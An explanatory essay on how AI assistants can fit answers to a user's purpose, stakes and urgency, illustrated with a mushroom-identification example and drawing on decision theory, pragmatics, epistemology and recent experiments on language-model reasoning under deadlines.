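# How AI systems should fit one question's answer to different users

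## What it means for an answer to depend on who asks

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can give everyone the same answer to a question or fit the answer to the person. Personalisation means changing a response because of who is asking, whether the user requested the change or the system inferred it. Search engines and recommender systems adapted to their users before chatbots did. AI assistants can adapt more because they are built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They write each response from scratch, so they can change almost anything about it, including how long they work before replying and how sure they must be before committing to an answer.

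Suppose four people photograph the same white mushroom, send the picture to an assistant, and ask, "Is this mushroom edible?" One is playing a quiz and has ten seconds to answer. This person needs only a yes or no, and loses a point for a wrong guess.

Another is a cook about to fry the mushroom. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns in *Mushrooms* that death caps, which cause most deaths from mushroom poisoning, are easy to mistake for harmless species and have no distinct taste or smell. Cooking does not destroy the toxin. A probable identification is no use to this cook, who needs to learn that a photograph is not enough and that the mushroom should not be eaten unless a trained expert has examined it.

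A parent sends the query because a small child has just swallowed a piece of the mushroom. The Victorian Poisons Centre in Australia took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half concerned children under five, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. The parent needs the poison centre's number and the advice to call it now, much more than a verdict on edibility. Symptoms of death cap poisoning typically take 6 to 24 hours to appear, so a poisoned child may seem well at first. The University of Kansas Health System tells callers not to wait for symptoms, and to save a piece of the mushroom if they can.

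The last of the four is a botany student with a free afternoon, who wants to know which features separate the species from its look-alikes, which of those features are visible in a photograph, and what the toxin does in the body. If the answer contains a mistake, the student will probably discover it from a textbook.

If the mushroom is a death cap, "no" is a true answer for all four users. The quiz player needs nothing more, but the answer is of almost no use to the parent.

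### Query, context and constraint

A query is the words the user sends. Context is anything else that affects what the best answer is, including earlier messages, stored facts about the user, the setting and the purpose. A query is underspecified when the best answer depends on facts the user has not given. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness suits many people but could harm someone with certain health conditions. The paper sorts the missing facts into attributes of the user, such as expertise, age or location, and the scope of the query, such as level of detail, format or intent.

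Queries that need more context are common. Malaviya and colleagues had three language models judge 3,580 queries from five collections used to test such models, and all three labeled 1,881 of them, a little over half, as needing more context. Judges comparing two responses also agreed with one another more often when they received some facts about the imagined user. Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among language models acting as judges and by about 3 to 5 points among human judges, though the human gain was only sometimes statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that judges without context each imagine a different user and grade the answer for that person.

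The mushroom query would be easy to miss in a survey of this kind because it looks like what Malaviya and colleagues call a closed-ended query, one with a specific, short answer (their example is the capital of France). It is underspecified because it leaves out what the user is about to do.

For the same reason, context includes more than who the user is. The cook and the parent could be the same person on different evenings, and a stored profile of that person's age, job and favourite recipes would be the same on both. Researchers who build artificial users to test search engines have to account for this. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, predict a user's next action from the task, the system, information about the user, and the history of the interaction. They keep these separate because the same user behaves differently on a different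 task.

A user constraint is a limit or preference that an answer should respect. The main ones here are urgency (how soon the user needs the answer), tolerated error (how large a chance of a wrong answer the user can accept) and preferred detail (how much explanation the user wants). *CoPA* (2026), a benchmark for personalised question answering, has six headings, including how reliable the user needs the answer to be, how well it fits what the user already knows, the user's tolerance for complexity, and the user's emotional expectations. Reliability corresponds closely to tolerated error, and tolerance for complexity to preferred detail. *CoPA* has no separate heading for urgency, although urgency matters more for the parent than almost anything else.

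Urgency and tolerance for error vary independently, although people in a hurry often accept a rough answer. The parent is in as much of a hurry as the quiz player but can accept no error, so a system that guessed whenever a user was in a hurry would serve the player and endanger the child. The cook also has a low tolerance for error but can turn off the stove and wait a day for an expert. The amount of detail a user wants varies independently too. The cook and the student both have time, but the cook wants a verdict with a reason, while the student wants to understand the reasons themselves.

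In the parent's case there is no time to check, but the best answer does not depend on the species. "Call the poison centre now" is right whether the mushroom is a death cap or came from a supermarket, so the assistant can be both fast and safe by leaving the literal question for later. "Don't eat it" is a similarly safe answer for the cook, though it may waste an edible mushroom. We can calculate how sure an assistant should be before it says yes by comparing the harm each kind of mistake would do.

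### Why two people get different answers

People who compare notes often find that an assistant has told them different things, and differences in their needs usually don't explain why. In early 2026, two colleagues with the same need on the same software project wanted to know whether a program that used OpenAI's models could make them reason for longer before answering. ChatGPT told one that this was impossible. It told the other, who asked essentially the same question from a separate account, that it was possible through a particular programming interface. The setting does exist, so the first colleague came away with a false belief.

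Chance alone could explain why two users get different answers to the same question. A language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If "yes" and "no" are both fairly likely first words, some runs will start with one and some with the other, and the rest of the answer will follow from that start. Developers can turn the randomness down so that the system always picks the most likely word. Even then, identical inputs can produce different outputs, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely words comes out ahead, and because companies change the software behind the product.

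Phrasing can also change the answer. The probabilities depend on every word in the input, so "Can I make it reason longer?" and "There's no way to make it reason longer, is there?" may get different replies even though both people want to know the same thing.

The remaining cause is context, which the model receives along with the query. The two accounts may have had different conversation histories and different instructions about how to reply.

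Of these causes, only context can justify different answers on the basis of users' needs. A random draw has no connection with the user, and a change of wording that leaves the need unchanged gives no reason to change the substance. A parent who writes "my son just ate this, is it edible?" has not only rephrased the question but also stated the need, so the answer should change. Context justifies a difference only where it bears on the need. If one colleague's history showed that they were a beginner, that would be a good reason to give them a longer explanation with sample code, but not to tell them the opposite fact.

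### How context reaches a language model

A language model's only information about a user comes from its training and the text it is given. Each time someone sends a query, the assistant's software builds a longer text around it, and the model continues that text. The answer depends partly on this text and partly on the settings that control how the model runs.

The most obvious part is the conversation itself. If the parent wrote two messages earlier that a child had eaten something in the garden, those words are still there when the query arrives. Switching personalisation off partway through does not remove them. Google notes that Gemini can still use earlier parts of a chat after the user turns off its use of past chats, instructions and connected apps.

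Standing instructions are text that the user writes once and the software adds to later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT's instructions cover what the assistant should know about the user and how it should respond. Claude has instructions for the whole account and separate ones for a project. Its styles govern only how it delivers an answer; Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* gives the examples of a concise style for quick answers and an explanatory one for learning. Google also offers instructions for Gemini. *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announces that Google has extended those for its office software from Docs to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail.

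Memory is information that the system keeps from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones, without the user having to write anything on purpose. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant items when they seem likely to improve a response. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that this feature is on by default for individual accounts and off by default for organisations.

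Claude's memory does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user chooses to include them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something worth including, so that Claude can account for it when suggesting recipes. The default protects privacy, but it also means the system usually will not have a fact that could make an answer dangerous unless the user mentions it again.

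Users can inspect some of this. Claude's settings list every remembered topic, and the user can edit or delete each one. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a similar summary for Gemini in November, officially for adult subscribers in the United States. ChatGPT can show the sources it drew on beneath a response, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. So the two colleagues could not have fully reconstructed why their answers differed, but they could have narrowed it down by asking several times to see how much the answer varied by chance, then asking again in a temporary chat with personalisation off.

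Settings for thinking time work differently, because they change how much the model does with the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels, in ascending order, as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Claude's effort levels run from Low to Max, and Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains that higher effort brings more thorough responses but takes longer and uses up the user's allowance faster. Google, by contrast, cut the Gemini app's menu to a single "Extended Thinking" option in July, according to Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change makes it easier to set up thinking* (2026).

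These menus let a user trade speed against thoroughness, but neither ChatGPT's nor Claude's lets the user set how much error to tolerate. The closest thing is Anthropic's advice to choose Max when correctness is critical and to expect a longer wait, which suits the cook but doesn't help the parent. A user who wants an answer only if the assistant is nearly certain has to say so. ChatGPT also gives people on its free plan a smaller model than subscribers get, so two parents with the same emergency may receive different answers because only one of them pays.

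### A fitting answer can still mislead

An answer can suit its user less well even when the evidence supports it just as well. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from queries to research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but the cited documents supported their claims about as well as before.

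The reverse case is more dangerous, as mushroom identification apps show. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times described a study that tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs, in which even the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven. Such a tool computes a ranked list of probabilities but shows the user a single name, with no sign of uncertainty. That answer is convenient for someone about to cook a mushroom, since it is instant and free of jargon. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that these apps may falsely reassure people, which can lead them to eat an unsafe mushroom or seek help too late.

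An assistant can mislead in this way without writing a false sentence. Suppose the cook has told the assistant always to keep replies short and leave out caveats, and it answers that button mushrooms are edible and very good fried in butter. The answer is true and as short as the cook wanted, but it leads the cook to believe that the mushroom on the chopping board is a button mushroom.

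## How the purpose of a question fixes the best answer

People usually ask a question because they have something to decide. The cook has to choose between eating the mushroom and throwing it away, and the quiz player between saying "edible" and saying "not edible". Robert van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to measure how much an answer helps with such a choice. (The author now writes the name van Rooij.)

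### The value of an answer

A decision problem, in van Rooy's sense, has three parts: the actions a person could take, the probability the person gives to each way the world might be, and a utility for every combination of the two. A utility is a number for how good or bad the outcome would be. The expected utility of an action a is its average utility over the possible states of the world w, weighted by how likely they are:

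EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The best choice is the action with the highest expected utility. An answer C changes the probabilities, so it can also change how good each action looks. Its value is the expected utility of the best action after the person learns C, minus the expected utility of the best action before:

UV(C) = max EU(a, C) − max EU(a)

Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the mushroom is edible. The quiz player gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. For the cook, a good meal counts as +1, poisoning as −1000 and going without as 0.

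| Action | If edible (95%) | If poisonous (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz player says "edible" | +1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Quiz player says "not edible" | −1 | +1 | −0.90 |
| Cook eats the mushroom | +1 | −1000 | −49.05 |
| Cook throws it away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player should say "edible" and the cook should not eat, although both start from the same belief. The figure of −1000 is a rough guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At 95% confidence, eating is a mistake whenever poisoning is more than 19 times as bad as a good meal is good. With the figure in the table, the cook would have to be more than 99.9% sure before eating.

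Suppose another identification tool raises the probability to 99%. The player's expected score goes up from 0.90 to 0.98, so the extra information is worth 0.08 of a point. The cook's expected utility from eating also improves, to −9.01, but throwing the mushroom away is still better, so the information doesn't change the cook's decision and has no value for it.

The result is different if an expert could settle the matter. Van Rooy calculates the value of asking a question by averaging the values of its possible answers, weighted by their probability. For the cook, there is a 95% chance that the expert will say "edible" and the cook will get a good meal, and a 5% chance that the cook will throw the mushroom away as planned, so asking is worth 0.95 of a good meal. The player already expects 0.90 points and could get at most 1, so asking is worth only a tenth of a point, which may not justify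 the time it takes.

A single answer can have a negative value on this measure. If the player learns something that cuts the probability of "edible" from 95% to 60%, "edible" is still the best guess, but its expected score falls to 0.20. The formula gives −0.70, although learning the fact did the player no harm. Statisticians often use a different measure, which uses the new information to compare the new best action with the old one. It gives zero here and is positive only when the answer changes the choice. The two measures always agree when averaged over all the answers a question might receive, and that average is never negative.

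So more information never makes a decision worse on average, as long as it is free. If that were the whole story, the longest answer would always be at least as good as the shortest. Users pay for information in time, though, while the system works and again while they read:

net value = UV(C) − cost of waiting − cost of reading

van Rooy uses effort only to break ties, preferring the less informative of two equally useful answers because it takes less work to process. Subtracting the costs goes further, since a slightly more useful answer can then lose to one that the user can read in a tenth of the time. The botany student pays little for either, but for the parent every minute of waiting may be expensive.

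In van Rooy's account, the probabilities belong to the person asking, but an assistant often has better information, and its answer affects what the person does. If it says "edible" and the cook takes this as settled, the cook will expect a good meal and eat. By the cook's new beliefs, the answer was worth +1, but the assistant was only 95% sure, and by its probabilities eating had an expected utility of −49.05. An assistant therefore has to predict what the user will do after reading the answer and judge that action by its own evidence. Benz, in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, builds on van Rooy's work by treating a question and its answer as one decision problem for two people who want the same outcome.

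### How much of an answer is enough

The purpose of a question also determines how complete the answer has to be. "Amsterdam" and "Amsterdam West" can both be true answers to "Where do you live?", but the first is enough for someone who only has to decide which city to travel to. Someone who has to know which side of the city you live on needs the second.

In another of van Rooy's examples, a person asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" and can walk to either the station or the palace. One or both might sell the paper. The answer "At the station" is incomplete because it leaves open whether the palace sells the paper too. But the person now knows where to walk, and a full list of sellers would not improve the choice.

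The parent is a harder case because, on van Rooy's measure, a question has no value if no possible answer would change what the person does. The parent should call the poison centre whatever the species, so the answer to the literal question is worth nothing, but the parent still badly needs a response. Van Rooy notes that a reply could solve someone's decision problem without addressing the question, and suggests ruling out such replies by requiring an answer to be about the question. That may be reasonable in a theory of what questions mean, but it would prevent an assistant from saying "call the poison centre now", which is the best response.

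Users often don't mention the decision behind their question, so whoever answers has to infer it. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes a model by Hawkins and colleagues that does this. The model first works out which question a person facing a given decision would ask an imaginary respondent who answers only "yes" or "no", weighing how much the likely answers would help against how much effort each question takes. It then uses the question the person actually asked to infer which decision they probably face. Finally, it scores possible responses on how informative they are and how useful they would be for that decision, and favours those that score well.

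### How people adapt their answers to strangers

People do something like this without any mathematics. In one experiment from *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), participants answered questions such as "Do you have iced tea?" for a café that had only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A plain "no" would have been correct, but people preferred to offer the iced coffee. Another experiment, with 130 participants, kept the available options the same but changed the reason for asking, and the suggestions changed too. Only 8% of the replies offered nothing, and only 3% listed everything. These participants were writing to imaginary customers and had been told to be helpful, so they may have taken more trouble than people usually do.

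Studies of people telling the time avoid this problem because the participants don't know that they are in an experiment. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often tell a stranger that it is 3:10. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) describes three experiments in France that investigated why. If nobody rounded, about 20% of answers would still be multiples of five minutes, so the researchers used the excess over 20% to estimate the share of people who rounded.

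When male science students in Paris were asked the time, 97% of those with analogue watches rounded their answers, as did 57% of those with digital watches. Laziness could explain the rounding on analogue watches, which are easier to read to the nearest five minutes, but rounding on a digital watch takes an extra step. The researchers concluded that many people make a small effort to give the listener a simpler number, although habit might explain some of the rounding.

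The researchers then changed the purpose of the question. In a shopping centre in Lille, an experimenter simply asked some people for the time, and asked others while holding a watch and explaining that it was going wrong. In the first group, 94% of people rounded the time, compared with 49% in the second.

The last experiment gave a subtler clue to the asker's purpose: experimenters in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris asked for the time and mentioned an appointment on the next hour or half hour. A two-minute error hardly matters at 3:08 if the appointment is at 3:30, but at 3:28 it might decide whether the person starts to hurry. Of the people who answered more than a quarter of an hour before the appointment, 97% rounded, compared with 75% of those who answered closer to it. So people responded to the purpose without being told that the exact minute mattered. An assistant should aim to do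 better than this, though, since most people in the later group still rounded, as did about half of those who knew that the stranger was setting a watch.

In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, Gibbs and Bryant (2008) reported four more experiments on real answers to "Do you have the time?" They also looked at the words around the number, including "almost", "uh" and "um", and at how long people paused. On their interpretation, these words and pauses help the listener see, for example, that a rounded answer is good enough. A written answer has no pauses, so an assistant that rounds has to show it with a word such as "about".

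A questioner's wording can reveal the purpose too. In Clark's *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), a caller telephoned 950 merchants in California with everyday requests. In one experiment, the caller asked 200 restaurants about credit cards in four ways. Clark reasoned that a person who asks "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" probably owns that card and needs only a yes or no. Someone who asks "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" probably owns several but not all of them and needs a list.

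The restaurants answered accordingly. Among those that could say yes, 6% volunteered a list of the cards they accepted when the caller asked about Master Charge, and none did when the caller asked about American Express. Just over half listed their cards when asked "Do you accept credit cards?", and about nine in ten did when asked about "any kinds of credit cards".

Clark also tested the effect of giving a reason. A caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than $5, after telling half of them "I want to buy some bourbon" and the other half "I've got $5 to spend". A customer with $5 needed to know whether that was enough, and 67% of the merchants in that group answered the literal question with a yes or no, compared with 50% in the other group. The difference was only just statistically significant. About two thirds of each group gave the actual price,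 which was useful to both kinds of customer.

### Truth and usefulness

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that conversation works because speakers cooperate, each contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) sets out the more specific rules, or maxims, that Grice derived from this principle. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of quality is to try to say what is true, which means not saying anything you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Grice's other maxims are to be relevant and to be clear.

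The Quantity rule explicitly ties how much to say to the purpose of the question, so it gives the quiz player one word and the botany student several paragraphs. A true answer can mislead because listeners assume that the speaker is following this rule. If a restaurant takes only one kind of credit card, it can truthfully say "yes" when a caller asks whether it accepts credit cards, but the caller will probably assume that it takes all the major ones. In Clark's calls, every restaurant that took a single card went on to name it, while only 60% of those that took all five cards then in use said which they took.

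Quality also depends on the purpose of the question, because it requires "adequate" evidence. Evidence that is adequate for answering a quiz question may be far from adequate for deciding what to eat.

Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that Grice gave truth too large a role. In their view, listeners expect relevance from a speaker, not literal truth, which is why exaggeration, metaphor and loose talk cause so little trouble. The digital watch wearers seem to support them, since they made an extra effort to say something less accurate. But in the version of relevance theory that Van der Henst and colleagues tested, the conclusions a listener is entitled to draw still have to be true. "It's 3:10" leads someone with a 3:30 appointment to the true conclusion that there is plenty of time, but it leads someone setting a watch to a false conclusion about the exact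 time. The theory therefore permits a loose statement only where the looseness does no harm to the person who asked, and "it's edible" would fail this test for the cook if the mushroom turned out to be a death cap.

Sumers, Ho, Griffiths and Hawkins (2023), in *Reconciling truthfulness and relevance as epistemic and decision-theoretic utility*, treat truthfulness and relevance as separate goals that a speaker has to balance. Truthfulness concerns how a statement affects the listener's beliefs, and relevance concerns how it affects the listener's choice. Their experiments used a game in which the truest statement and the most useful one could differ. When the two goals conflicted, people gave up some of one for some of the other, without always putting either first.

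The mushroom example shows how such a conflict might arise. Telling the cook "that's a death cap" would be relevant, because the cook would throw the mushroom away, but the evidence suggests it is probably false. "It's probably edible" is true but could get the cook killed. A better answer is both true and relevant: the mushroom is probably edible, but a photograph can't rule out a deadly species, so the cook shouldn't eat it. An assistant can avoid many of the conflicts that a speaker in a restricted game can't, because it can write more than one sentence. People are willing to trade away some truth in a game, but that is no reason for an assistant to do so.

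### Do higher stakes change what a person knows?

Suppose the mushroom is edible, and the cook and the quiz player have the same evidence that it is. Could the player know this while the cook does not?

Philosophers usually approach this through a pair of cases that Keith DeRose published in 1992. A couple drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, planning to deposit their pay, and see long queues. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier and says he knows it will be open tomorrow. In one version, little depends on whether he is right. In the other, the couple have written an important cheque that will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday. The wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He says he doesn't and had better go in to make sure. Both of his answers seem right, though his evidence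 is the same in each version.

DeRose's explanation is that the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others, much as "tall" sets a higher standard when we talk about basketball players than when we talk about children. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) makes the stronger claim that what is at stake for a person helps determine whether that person knows something.

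Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009) by arguing that if you know something, you can rationally act on it. On this principle, the cook doesn't know that the mushroom is edible, because eating it would be irrational. The quiz player can act on the same evidence, and so may know it. Philosophers who think that knowledge depends only on truth and evidence have to reject the principle and accept that a person could know a mushroom is edible and still be right not to eat it for fear of poison. This sounds strange, but they can reply that it does so because people normally mention what they know to show what is safe to do.

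In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues tested the intuition behind the bank cases. They gave a version of the story to people in many countries and found that raising the stakes made little or no difference to whether people said the character knew. This weakens arguments that rely on how people ordinarily talk about knowledge. It matters less for Fantl and McGrath, whose argument rests mainly on the principle about action.

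An assistant can fit its answers to users before this dispute is settled, because everyone in it accepts the weaker claim that stakes change what it is rational to do. The calculation for the cook and the player relies only on that claim, since the probability is 95% in every row and only the utilities differ. Stanley and a traditional philosopher would both tell the cook not to eat the mushroom, though Stanley would say the cook doesn't know it is edible, while the traditional philosopher might say the cook knows but shouldn't take the risk.

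Nejati-Mehr and colleagues apply the weaker claim to speech. In their example, Norma, a careful person who is occasionally wrong, has read the weather report and believes that it won't rain. Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, and asks her about the weather. Norma has good reason for her belief and can act on it herself, but she shouldn't tell Bob without qualification that it won't rain, because he wouldn't want to rely on her word if he knew how she had formed the belief. She could do so if Bob were only deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk. They propose adding a maxim called Consideration to Grice's list, under which speakers shouldn't assert something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the stakes, wouldn't rely on it after seeing their evidence. Norma can still help the hiker by telling him what the forecast was and how far she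 trusts it.

By the same reasoning, the assistant may fit its advice to the user's purpose, but not its estimate of the probability. It can tell the quiz player to answer "edible" and the cook to throw the mushroom away, but if either of them asks how likely the mushroom is to be edible, the answer is 95%.

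## Urgency and the time spent on an answer

It takes time to work out that a mushroom is 95% likely to be edible. Since some users can wait for a better estimate and others can't, an assistant has to know when an answer is good enough to give.

### When to stop thinking

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it and improves that answer if left to run. A simple example is identifying a mushroom by comparing it with one photograph after another and keeping the best match so far. Someone who instead works through the questions in a field guide has no answer until the last question. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988, and Shlomo Zilberstein developed the theory in the 1990s.

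Eric Horvitz, who was building systems to advise doctors, came to a similar idea by thinking about the harm caused by delay. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), first presented in 1987, separates how much an answer helps a decision from the burdens of getting it. These burdens include harm to a patient while the doctor waits, and the doctor's trouble if the reasons for a recommendation are hard to follow.

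Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, used this distinction to calculate when a system should stop. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, and the quality of the answer after t seconds is

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here e is about 2.718 and τ (tau) sets the pace. The answer reaches 63% of full quality after τ seconds, 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ, so each second adds less than the one before. If each second of delay costs c, the net value is

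V(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ) − ct

At time t, quality is rising at a rate of (1/τ)e^(−t/τ) per second, while the cost rises at c. The system should carry on as long as the first number is larger and stop when they are equal, because from then on the next second adds less quality than it costs. Setting them equal and solving for t gives the best stopping time:

t* = τ × ln(1/(cτ))

For a system with τ = 20 seconds, the rule gives these times:

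| Cost of each second (c) | Best time to stop | Quality by then | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78 s | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 46 s | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 18 s | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 or more | at once | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows because even the first second adds no more than 1/20, or 0.05, to the quality. Horvitz and Breese's own example has τ = 10 seconds. When they doubled the penalty for delay from 0.04 to 0.08 per second, the best time fell from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, and the net value fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

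A slower system should not always take more time. If each second of delay lowers an answer's value by 0.02, a system with τ = 5 should take about 12 seconds and one with τ = 20 about 18, but one with τ = 50 should not start, because its answer improves too slowly to make up for the delay.

The formula also assumes that the system starts with nothing, but an assistant often has a decent answer before it does any work. If the starting quality is q, the best time becomes τ × ln((1 − q)/(cτ)). With q = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the best time falls from 78 seconds to 32, and once c reaches 0.005, it is best to answer at once. The parent is an extreme case. The advice "Call the poison centre" doesn't depend on the species, so q is close to 1 and waiting would gain almost nothing.

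The harm from a delay rarely grows at a constant rate. For the quiz player, waiting does no harm for ten seconds and then loses the point, so the assistant should use most of that time but leave the player enough to read one word and press a button. The answer's quality may not rise smoothly either. A mathematical proof can be worthless until its last step, and a system that looked only one second ahead would stop just before it. Horvitz and Breese point out that when quality doesn't level off steadily, there may be several promising places to stop, and the system has to compare them.

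### How language models behave when time is short

A language model that reasons before it answers is not automatically an anytime algorithm, because if its reasoning is cut off, the user gets no answer. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, tested what answers models could give from unfinished reasoning. They let seven models reason at length, then asked each one to answer from only the first part of its reasoning. They kept between 100 and 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) for trip-planning problems, and between 200 and 1,600 for competition mathematics and advanced science questions.

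Their Anytime Index rewards a model for getting good early:

Anytime Index = area under the curve of the best score so far ÷ (range of budgets × best score any method reached)

Suppose two models both score 0.5 with 100 tokens and 0.9 with 300. If one scores 0.9 at 200 tokens and the other still scores 0.5, their indexes are 0.89 and 0.67, though a test of only the final score would not distinguish them. With ordinary prompts, the seven tested models' averages over the three kinds of problem ranged from 0.39 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for Grok-3-mini. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the spread between them matters more than the exact scores.

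Because the index uses the best score so far, it doesn't show when more reasoning made the answers worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B got 32% of the mathematics problems right at the largest budget but 44% on average over all the budgets, so it must have done better at some smaller budget. An anytime algorithm is supposed to keep its best answer, but a model can only do this if it can tell which answer was best.

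Models improved when Zhang and colleagues showed each one examples of its own good and bad reasoning, matched for length. The average index rose for all seven models, by between 1 and 11 points out of 100. Other researchers train models by cutting off their reasoning at random points and rewarding the answers they can give there. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe this method and try to improve it in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*.

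In these tests, the software enforced the cutoff. Managing its own time is harder for a model, because it has no clock and gets the time only if the software writes it into the text. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer as manager and candidate. Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and every word used up time at the speed of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute. The model was a version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT.

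When the software stated the time limit only at the start, the pairs of models reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. When it added the time remaining to every message, they reached one in 97 of 300, or 32%. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the models accepted them far more readily when they were shown the time remaining. The models were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of an amount of time.

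The models closed more deals when each message carried, instead of a countdown, a reminder that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep track of the time themselves, which worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1, worse for GPT-4.1, and did not help GPT-5-mini. So an assistant that reads "I have five minutes" at the start of a conversation may well behave, four minutes later, as if five minutes remained. The software around the model has a clock, so it could give the model the time.

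### What a deadline throws away

The stopping rule treats quality as growing at the same pace for every question, but hard questions take longer, and thinking often helps most on them. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) showed how much this can matter in a simulated automated laboratory, where a model reads measurements and decides whether to accept or reject a sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting scores about 0. If the model's answer comes too late, the laboratory rejects the sample.

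Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, made 1,200 such decisions twice, once answering directly and once allowed to think first. The researchers timed each answer and worked out which ones would have met a 2.1-second deadline. In thinking mode, 45% would have. Those answers were worth an average of 0.051 points each, compared with 0.251 for the late ones.

The explanation is that the deadline discarded the answers that thinking had improved. Of the thinking-mode answers that arrived on time, 96% involved no thinking, so they were much like the direct answers. The late ones typically contained a couple of hundred tokens of reasoning, and those with more than 400 tokens were worth 0.53.

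Anyone who measured speed and quality separately would have missed this. The thinking answers were worth 0.16 on average, and 45% of 0.16 is about 0.073, but the laboratory would have received only 0.023 per decision. If s is the share of answers that arrive on time, the overestimate is

s × (1 − s) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

which here comes to 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.20, or about 0.05. Comparing only similar decisions with one another shrank the gap, but the prediction was still about twice the true figure. Direct answers delivered 0.048, so under this deadline the model did better without thinking. A repeat with 300 new decisions again found that late answers were worth more, but this time thinking came out slightly ahead overall, so the ranking of the two modes is uncertain.

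In a separate experiment, thinking before answering helped more when the deadline was longer. Its advantage over direct answers was 0.005 points with 2.1 seconds allowed and 0.123 points with 60 seconds. The best model also depended on the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking did best of the configurations tested, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 delivered almost nothing because most of its answers were late. From 4 seconds on, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did better than Sonnet without thinking.

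One remedy is to request the quick and thoughtful answers at the same time and use the quick one only if the thoughtful one doesn't arrive by the deadline. This gives the whole system the anytime property that the model lacks. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers, it did slightly better than the best single mode for each deadline, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live trial at the two shortest deadlines was inconclusive. For a user in a hurry, the fallback matters as much as the model. Which fallback is safe depends on the error penalty, the loss from a wrong answer. For the cook, "Don't eat it" is a good fallback if the identification never arrives.

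Outside events also set the deadline, and the model's thinking takes up only part of the time before it. In one of the laboratory experiments, preparing and queueing the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so nearly every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline however fast the model was. In another, raising the number of simultaneous requests on a single graphics chip from 8 to 56 tripled the total text produced but cut the share of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline from 79% to 1.4%. The parent's time likewise starts running when the child swallows the mushroom, before the model receives the query.

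### The time it takes to read and act

For the user, the clock is still running when the answer appears:

time to finish acting = waiting + reading as far as the action + carrying it out

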